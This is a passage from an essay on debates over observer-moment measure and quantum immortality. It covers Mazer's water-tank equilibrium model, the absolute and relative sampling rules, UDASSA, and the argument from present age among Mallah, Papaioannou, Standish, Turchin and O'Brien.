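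Symmetric similarities also upset the ranking. Suppose three moments, A, B and C, each have similarity 15/7 to themselves, A–B and B–C have similarity 5/7, and A–C has similarity 0. The only solution with some measure on every moment is p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). B gets the least measure, although it is the only moment linked to both of the others. The table gives this case and two others. It shows similarities only up to a common factor, because doubling them all halves every p, and rescaling the total to 1 cancels the change.

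| To itself | A–B and B–C | A–C | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/3 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

The values 3, 2 and 0 give (1, −1, 1), which can't be probabilities because B's value is negative. Arguably, A and C can't both be so close to B and still have nothing in common. Raising their similarity from 0 to 4/3 puts all three values between 0 and 1, but B still has the lowest probability.

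The cause is the factor p(x) in Mazer's formula. Every flow into x is proportional to p(x), so p(x) cancels from the equilibrium condition for x. The remaining condition is that the similar moments around x, including x itself, have a fixed total weight, so a moment with close neighbours needs little measure of its own. Google's links, by contrast, exist before anyone calculates the ranking. If the weights 3 and 1 from the top row were fixed links, with each moment's chances in proportion to them, the equilibrium would be (4/13, 5/13, 4/13) and B would come first. But Mazer put p(x) into the formula to keep white rabbits rare. Without it, similarity alone would have to exclude them, and a white-rabbit moment may be as similar to the present one as an ordinary moment.

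Similarity could instead be asymmetric, for example if S(x → y) measured how much of moment y is remembered in moment x, but then the two sets of equations usually conflict. The tanks of 40, 40 and 20 litres fit Mazer's formula if S(A → B), S(B → C) and S(C → A) are all 2.5, S(B → A) is 1.25 and the rest are zero. If S(C → A) is instead 2, the printed equations require p(A) = 0.5, while equilibrium requires p(A) = 0.4.

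A simple repair is to divide S(y → x) p(x) by the sum of the same product over everything that could follow y. The probabilities of moving from y to each possible successor then add up to 1, and the altered example goes back to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This keeps the passing rule and allows a direction in time, but it doesn't give the unique solution Mazer wanted. Any moment with some similarity to itself could hold all the measure, repeat forever, and still satisfy the equations. The repair also doesn't help when S is symmetric, since the cases in the table come out as before.

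### Do the two sampling rules agree?

Standish illustrated his objection to combining the two sampling rules with a moment z that comes before y. Under the ASSA, z has a positive probability. The RSSA samples only from the successors of the present moment, so the chance that z comes next after y is zero. He concluded that the two assumptions "do not add up!"

Mazer had already proposed applying the ASSA to the current observer-moment and the RSSA to the next one. In the tank example, someone who doesn't know which moment they are in should assign a probability of 0.4 to being in B now, and also 0.4 to being in B next. Someone who knows they are in A should be certain that B comes next. These probabilities are compatible, just as the chance of rain on an average day can differ from the chance of rain tomorrow given today's clouds. Similarly, Standish's z can have one probability of being the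 current moment and a different probability of following y.

Mazer's reply works as long as the equilibrium condition holds. When George Levy called the two approaches incompatible, Mazer asked for a case that met the condition but in which they would predict different things. Levy's next message didn't give one. The quantum gun doesn't qualify, because it violates the condition. The weights of the surviving moments run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, while under the RSSA each moment leads to the next with certainty. If all the water in one tank flows into the next, the next can't hold half as much. Mazer must either give up the halving weights or send half of the flow from each moment somewhere other than the click, into experiences that don't continue the experimenter's story. The two rules are therefore compatible only if one of them is changed to predict something different about the gun.

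Births raise a similar problem. Standish samples the moment of birth by absolute measure because it has no predecessor. In an earlier post, he had said that one can compute the ASSA's measure by adding up RSSA values along the histories that lead from birth to a given moment. In the tank model, a moment that nothing flows into must be empty. Mazer accepted this and concluded that streams of consciousness have no beginning, because if water is never destroyed, it can't be created either. In Standish's version, births keep adding water and no stream ever ends, so a finite set of tanks can't stay at a constant level.

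Levy had a more basic complaint, that absolute probability is as dubious as an absolute frame of reference in space. With a vast or infinite number of observer-moments, each has an infinitesimal absolute probability. Levy thought that such a quantity is meaningful only once it is normalised, which makes it a conditional probability. This objection doesn't rule out absolute probability, since ratios between tiny quantities can be definite. Levy also said that the chance of passing from one given conscious moment to another is infinitesimal, because a physical state has so many more ways to decay into something unconscious. By that reasoning, relative measure needs normalising too. Infinity does cause a different problem for Mazer. If every moment led only to older ones, without limit, the water would keep moving along an endless row of tanks and never settle.

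### Where the numbers might come from

Finney had a candidate for absolute measure that didn't depend on links. He and others had suggested p(x) = 1/2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, so each extra bit halves the measure. This became known as UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and the ASSA. King and Ravid explain in *UDASSA* that it is universal in the sense that the likelihood ratio between it and any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on how complicated the other assumption is.

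The formula has drawbacks. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens selling black boxes that they say can solve the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, and no ordinary computer can solve it in general. The sample box passes every test, but an artificial intelligence that reasons with Finney's measure still assigns zero probability to such devices existing and attributes all the correct answers to luck.

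Finney's measure does not cover transitions, and he saw no way to get them. Copies of a person might exist in the past, in the future or in universes far apart, and he asked how one could link them all as predecessors and successors. Mazer's S at least provides a way to do this, because it depends only on the contents of two moments, not on where they occur.

Standish told Finney to use the Born rule, which means letting the state y evolve for a time t under the Schrödinger equation and measuring its overlap with the state x. (The formula in Standish's post gives the overlap itself, which one has to square to get a probability.) This rule is far more definite than similarity, and it comes from a well-tested theory. But it links states of one quantum system, so it doesn't apply to Finney's copies in separate universes. It also takes physics as given, whereas Mazer, like Marchal, hoped that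 the appearance of a physical universe would emerge from the probabilities of observer-moments. Standish claimed that his paper "Why Occam's Razor" derived quantum mechanics from an ensemble of equally likely bit strings. Finney (2005), in *Questions on Russell's "Why Occam" paper*, wrote that he had tried to read it but never really understood it.

Mitra doubted that transitions were needed at all. Mazer had said that without similarity, experience might jump between radically different moments. Mitra asked how anyone could tell if it did, since memories of earlier experiences are part of the present one. On his view, a theory only has to give low measure to moments with inconsistent memories. Mazer's own analogy supports Mitra. In the tank model only the tanks contain memories, so a molecule could arrive from a completely different life without any sign of the change.

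Papaioannou wanted to drop the other half of the model. He agreed that relative measure helps determine which moment comes next, but thought that absolute measure makes no difference to the person. He imagined someone whose measure on Monday is a trillion times what it is on Sunday or Tuesday, and asked whether that person would get stuck in Monday or find that time had slowed down. Critics of quantum immortality had told him that such a person is much more likely to find himself alive on Monday, but Papaioannou couldn't see what that meant when Monday lasts only 24 hours.

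In the tank model, water can't simply flow from Sunday to Monday to Tuesday with those levels. Either a great deal of water enters Monday from other lives and leaves for other lives, or Monday's moments repeat about a trillion times on average before Tuesday comes. In the second case the person does get stuck, without noticing. Someone who knows that it is Monday still learns nothing from the measure, as Papaioannou said. It matters only to a person who has lost track of the day, who by Mazer's rule should be almost sure that it is Monday. Papaioannou saw no need for that kind of guess, because he pictured each life as a single thread, which he assumed runs from birth to infinity, with one moment experienced at a time.

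## Whether experience must continue, and why we are not very old

Papaioannou's thread can run to infinity only if every moment of experience has a successor. Mazer did not always believe that every moment has one. In the 2001 reply to Mallah, Mazer allowed that a continuous stream could end in a "null observer-moment", meaning death. Each moment would have a small chance of passing into it, and over enough time the total chance could become large. Even then, Mazer thought some thought experiments make immortality very plausible if streams can split and merge.

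By June 2005, Mazer had accepted "the immortality of all streams of consciousness". A null moment is hard to fit into the water-tank analogy because it would be a tank that takes in water and never pumps any out, so all the water would eventually drain into it. The other tanks could hold steady if the null tank pumped its water back into the first moments of new lives, but death would then be only a gap between lives that nobody experiences. In February 2009, in the exchange about Chalmers, Mazer again treated it as an open question whether a suitable next brain state is enough to guarantee a next moment.

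### Outliving every accident

In a single universe, it is not obvious that a suitable brain state will always exist. In April 2005, in a thread called *many worlds theory of immortality*, Mazer and Papaioannou discussed whether a mind could last forever by multiplying. Papaioannou imagined a friend who lives on a computer network that grows without limit. The number of copies doubles in each generation, so generation n has 2ⁿ of them, and each copy has a probability k of deletion. If even one survives, the network restores the others. The friend suffers "Real Death" only if a whole generation goes at once, and the chance of never suffering it is

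(1 − k)(1 − k²)(1 − k⁴)(1 − k⁸) …

Papaioannou believed that this converges to a value between 0 and 1 but did not work it out. For k = ½ it is about 35%, and almost all the danger comes in the first three generations.

He then let the deletion rate vary randomly between generations. Since the rate could stay arbitrarily close to 1 for an arbitrarily long run, he concluded that Real Death becomes certain. Mazer replied that the more copies there are, the closer to 1 the rate must come to destroy them all, and the less likely that is. Mazer also thought it unrealistic for all the copies to share one rate, and said somebody would have to do the maths, which would probably be "pretty hairy".

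If the rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average chance of losing all 2ⁿ copies is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the chance of never losing them all is ½ × ⅔ × ⅘ × 8/9 × …, or about 21%. Mazer was therefore right about this case. But if each generation has a fixed chance, however small, of an accident that destroys every copy at once, Papaioannou's conclusion holds. Two days later Papaioannou conceded that Mazer had made the better case, though he still suspected that the varying rate would ruin the model.

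Doubling is far more than the friend needs. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* shows that if the copies face independent risks, their number need only grow with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has an even chance of destruction in each period, and there are 2 log₂ t copies in period t. The risk of losing them all in period t is then 1/t², and these risks add up to a finite total. Even by the millionth period, this takes only about 40 copies. So a person might live forever without relying on many-worlds. Anyone who hopes to do so has to explain why they are still so young.

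### The argument from present age

If a life lasts a million years and has equal measure in each year, the chance of finding oneself under 100 is 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. If lives have their ordinary length, that chance is close to 1. A 40-year-old who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore put the odds at about 10,000 to 1 against the million-year life. For an endless life of constant measure, the chance of being under 100 is zero, so Mallah concludes that nobody who finds themselves within a normal lifespan has an infinite afterlife.

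Mallah accepts that in many-worlds some survivors exist at every age, but he claims that their measure falls so fast that the infinite tail adds up to a finite total. If a person's measure stayed level until 100 and then halved every year, all the years after 100 together would have as much measure as one ordinary year. Mallah does not count such a tail as immortality "in any meaningful sense".

An obvious reply is that even an immortal must be 40 at some point, and would then reason the same way and be wrong. Mallah grants this, but says that such moments have an effective probability of zero, like picking exactly π at random from the numbers between 0 and 10, and that a method that fails only then is more reliable than any theory in physics. This is persuasive only to someone who already treats the present moment as a random draw from a whole life. Papaioannou did not treat it that way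 and could say that every endless life starts with a first century, but Mazer did, and so had to find another way to reconcile immortality with being young.

### Jumps and amnesia

One of Mazer's suggestions in 2001 relied on there always being some chance, however small, of passing to an unrelated moment. For someone who has just fallen off a cliff, the moments that continue that person's life have very little weight. Each unrelated moment is far less likely, but there are a great many of them. If the continuations had a combined weight of 1 and the unrelated moments a combined weight of 99, the person would have a 99% chance of waking up as somebody else, elsewhere in the multiverse, from a dream of falling. Experience could then be endless even though each successive person had a finite body and memory.

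In June 2005 Mazer called the general idea "immortality with amnesia" and described two gentler forms of it in a post that Standish quoted in full. As death approaches, a stream of experience might pass into simpler and simpler moments, then grow more complex again as the life of a different person who remembers nothing. Or a future intelligence might wipe most of its memory to live a human life, which it would recover and absorb at the end. Mazer later used this replaying of lives against the doomsday argument. The larger mind would at least remember the life, but it would also be extremely old, so for young moments to be typical it must spend nearly all its time on replays. If it spent one year as itself for every 80-year replay, 80 out of 81 of its moments would seem human.

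Mazer's equilibrium condition requires some forgetting of this kind. Let p(n) be the total measure of all moments that remember n years of life. If remembered age only ever rose, all the measure at age n would pass to age n + 1, so equilibrium would require p(n + 1) = p(n) at every age. Infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1, so some moments must lead to moments that remember fewer years.

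Now suppose that each year brings a 1 in 80 chance of a reset to age zero. The levels then hold steady at

p(n) = (1/80)(79/80)ⁿ.

The mean age is 79. The chance of finding oneself under 100 is about 72%, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the million-year life, and the chance of being over 1,000 is about 1 in 290,000. Mallah's argument fails against this kind of immortality because one should expect to find oneself young.

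However, a population in which 1 in 80 people dies each year, and a newborn replaces each of them, has the same distribution of ages, so we couldn't distinguish the two by surveying people's ages or memories. Mazer adds a link from one person's last moment to another person's first. A reset differs from a death followed by an unrelated birth only if such links are real. Anciaux, who identified a person with their memories, would have to call a reset a death. Someone who believes in resets can still expect to experience something after their last remembered moment, but without the same memories, character or friends, which are most of what people hope to keep by surviving.

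Turchin is more hopeful in *Forever and Again* (2018), a paper on the practical consequences of quantum immortality. He distinguishes identity as a chain of memories from identity as a chain of connected moments, and expects the two to coincide again because in some timeline the amnesiac will regain the lost memories. He compares this to waking from a bizarre dream and remembering who one is. In Mazer's model such recoveries must be rare, since each one adds a whole former life to the remembered age.

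Mitra also used a dream, but as evidence against immortality. He had a nice dream that ended, although the version of him inside it should have had an infinite life expectancy if immortality were true. Papaioannou answered that if Mitra remembered the dream, that version had continued as Mitra, and if he had forgotten it, other versions of him still remembered it.

### The twin copied 1,000 times

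Mazer's other suggestion in 2001 was that young moments might have more measure than old ones. The argument for it uses the traveller whom a machine duplicates in Moscow and Washington, a year before an election decides which copy somebody will duplicate 1,000 times. Suppose that the two parties are equally likely to win. Whoever wins, 1,000 of the traveller's 1,001 eventual descendants remember arriving in the matching city. If the descendants count towards the chance of arriving in each city, the traveller has a 1000/1001 chance of finding themselves in Washington if a Democrat is going to win, and a 1/1001 chance if a Republican is. Bayes' theorem then gives

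P(Democrat wins, given Washington) = 1000/1001,

or about 99.9%, a year before the vote. The copy in Moscow is equally confident of the opposite result.

Mallah's rule, which maximises the share of correct guesses, gives only 50%, because there are two travellers at the time of the guess and one of them is wrong. Mazer needs the later copying to affect an earlier moment. In the April 2005 thread, Finney held that copying a mind doubles its measure, while the splitting of worlds does not, but he was talking about moments after the copying. Mazer asked what the measure doubles relative to, since copying a whole planet would not change its inhabitants' measures relative to one another.

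A young moment with many descendants is like the twin whom the election favours. Mazer thought that we might be living just before a "technological singularity", a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology that could make indefinite survival seem natural. The first people to upload their minds would have the most time to copy and expand themselves, so their early moments might have especially high measure. One would then be less likely to go to the guillotine in the first place, rather than escaping only once it was falling, because the most likely moments would be those with good ordinary prospects of a long life.

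The equilibrium condition, which Mazer adopted later, undermines this answer. When one moment splits into 1,000 copies, each copy gets a thousandth of its measure, so the total stays the same. A young moment may therefore have more measure than any single old one, but if no measure is lost, all the moments at age 30 together have no more than all the moments at age 3,000. Mallah's argument is about these totals, which only the resets reduce in Mazer's own model.

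### The replies of 2009

Mallah used the same arithmetic when Standish attacked his paper in February 2009. Standish argued that if measure falls with age, the youngest moments have the most of it, so Mallah's argument "predicts that we should be neonatal infants". Mallah replied that when someone develops into N different states, each has 1/N of the original measure, so only deaths reduce the total. If 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, being 30 is only slightly less probable than being 4. Since adulthood lasts longer than childhood, one should expect to be an adult.

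Standish had written in a book that this problem was a *reductio ad absurdum* of Mallah's argument, but he now withdrew most of that objection. He agreed that measure might decline too slowly over the first 80 years to tell us much, and wrote that his objection "may be overegged". He kept his main complaint, that Mallah assumed the ASSA.

Papaioannou illustrated that complaint with the two computers that run the same minute of experience and then hand over to a single third machine. Mallah said that a person on the network who had not looked at the clock, and knew only that the time was near the changeover, should assign a probability of 2/3 to its being the earlier minute. Papaioannou answered that the person does look at the clock and, having seen that it is the earlier minute, can be certain of reaching the later one, even if the ratio of measures is 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. Both are right, because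 Mallah's answer is about which minute it is now and Papaioannou's is about what comes next.

Mallah and Papaioannou disagreed about a further case, in which somebody makes extra copies of Papaioannou today and switches them off while he sleeps. Mallah said that Papaioannou could not know tonight whether he was an extra, and so would probably not be around tomorrow. Papaioannou replied that if he is an extra and the original wakes up, he has survived. Mallah's answer is hard to defend, because he says in his own paper that an experimenter who vanishes has nothing to fear if a copy appears elsewhere at the same moment. He can still say that less consciousness exists tomorrow than today, which is a reason to regret the loss of the copies but doesn't show that any particular stream of experience stops.

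Anciaux thought that any measure above zero was enough for experience to continue. If a 1,000-year-old with all his memories exists in some branch, that life is real to the person living it, and every moment has a successor. Mallah agreed that the measure was not zero but called it negligible, like that of the moments in which one is "king of the demons", and said that "most of 'you'" would not live such a life. They agreed about what exists but differed over whether the question was if anyone continues or how many do.

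Another list member, Brent Meeker, wondered why branching doesn't make us feel less conscious if it keeps dividing our measure. Mazer replied that measure concerns how likely an experience is, not how it feels, and that winning the lottery doesn't make one's consciousness fade. Anciaux concluded that measure can't be an argument against immortality, but this doesn't follow, because an experience can be vivid and still be one that nobody should expect. Mazer answered that Anciaux was relying on truths about the first-person perspective and ought to say so.

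George Levy questioned whether measure falls at all. He suggested it might grow with entropy, as the number of states open to a person increases, so even a 90-year-old could be gaining measure. Mallah pointed out that this would favour high-entropy branches and make unstable nuclei decay faster than the Born rule predicts. Experiments rule that out unless the effect is tiny. Mallah also praised the idea for being testable.

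### Merging minds and the cost of mortality

Turchin's answer to declining measure resembles Mazer's slide into simpler moments. He imagines two women called Alice whose memories differ only in the colour of their first cup. When dementia makes both forget it, they become the same person, and according to Turchin the measure of "Alice" doubles. If one of them then died, the measure would return to its earlier value. Each further forgotten bit doubles the measure again, so losing 1,000 bits would make up for 1,000 pulls of the quantum gun's trigger. Turchin acknowledges the absurd implication that people would benefit from hitting themselves on the head with a stone. He is also not sure that such merging happens in many-worlds, as opposed to a very large universe.

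The merger doesn't answer Mallah anyway. There are two Alices both before and after they forget the cup, so the amount of consciousness has not grown, and it falls by half when one dies. In Mazer's terms, merging is two tanks flowing into one, which can make a simple state a common place to end up but can't replace water that has left the system. Another of Turchin's defences is that someone who cares only about having some future experience need not care how many branches contain it. He does not think this makes the gun safe, and warns that anyone who tried it would probably be badly injured and that, if death is impossible, there is no escape from suffering.

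Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) is aimed at supporters of many-worlds who want to add as little as possible to the physics. O'Brien first considers Papineau's point about the surviving *I*, which implies that surviving the gun is no evidence for many-worlds. The philosopher Roger White similarly objects to using a multiverse to explain why the constants of physics permit life, because other universes do not make it more likely that *this* one permits life. Anyone who accepts Papineau's reasoning should therefore give up the multiverse explanation too, although Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all treated it as a serious option.

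Mallah accepts the multiverse explanation but denies that survivors of the gun have evidence for many-worlds. If 200 people out of 10 billion each face the gun once, about 100 survive on either theory, and they make up the same fraction of all observers. Turchin objects that this depends on the number of rounds being small. After 20 rounds, a single world would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing any survivors. Mallah concedes a similar point about someone who is the only observer that ever existed, but adds that one more pull of the trigger would still halve that person's measure.

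O'Brien then asks what someone should expect before pulling the trigger. The Born rule settles what will happen across all the branches, but not whether a person thinking only of their own experience has to count the branches where they have none. Wallace's proof that rational agents must follow the Born rule starts from a given set of possible rewards, so it can't be used to show whether oblivion belongs among them. O'Brien argues that calling the believer in immortality mistaken requires accepting either a hidden essence of personal identity or an objective fact about what it is rational to value. Mallah accepts neither. He says that no utility function is correct or incorrect, and relies on asking believers whether they would relive the same moments rather than die. By his account, everyone he has discussed it with turns out to want more measure.

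If there is no fact of the matter, O'Brien suggests choosing the attitude people could live with. In his story, fusion reactors power the world for decades before physicists discover that the reactors should trigger vacuum decay within minutes. People conclude that they survive only in rare branches, and after some initial terror most of them come to believe in quantum immortality and leave the reactors on. This is a poor test because it includes only survivors, and any deadly habit looks tolerable to people it has not yet killed. O'Brien partly admits this when he notes that the mortalists who change their minds have far more dead successors than living ones.

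Nearly everyone in this dispute also assumes that many-worlds can supply the Born rule. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that it cannot, for structural reasons. A supporter of many-worlds who accepted every step of O'Brien's case could still point to their own age as evidence that they will not live forever.
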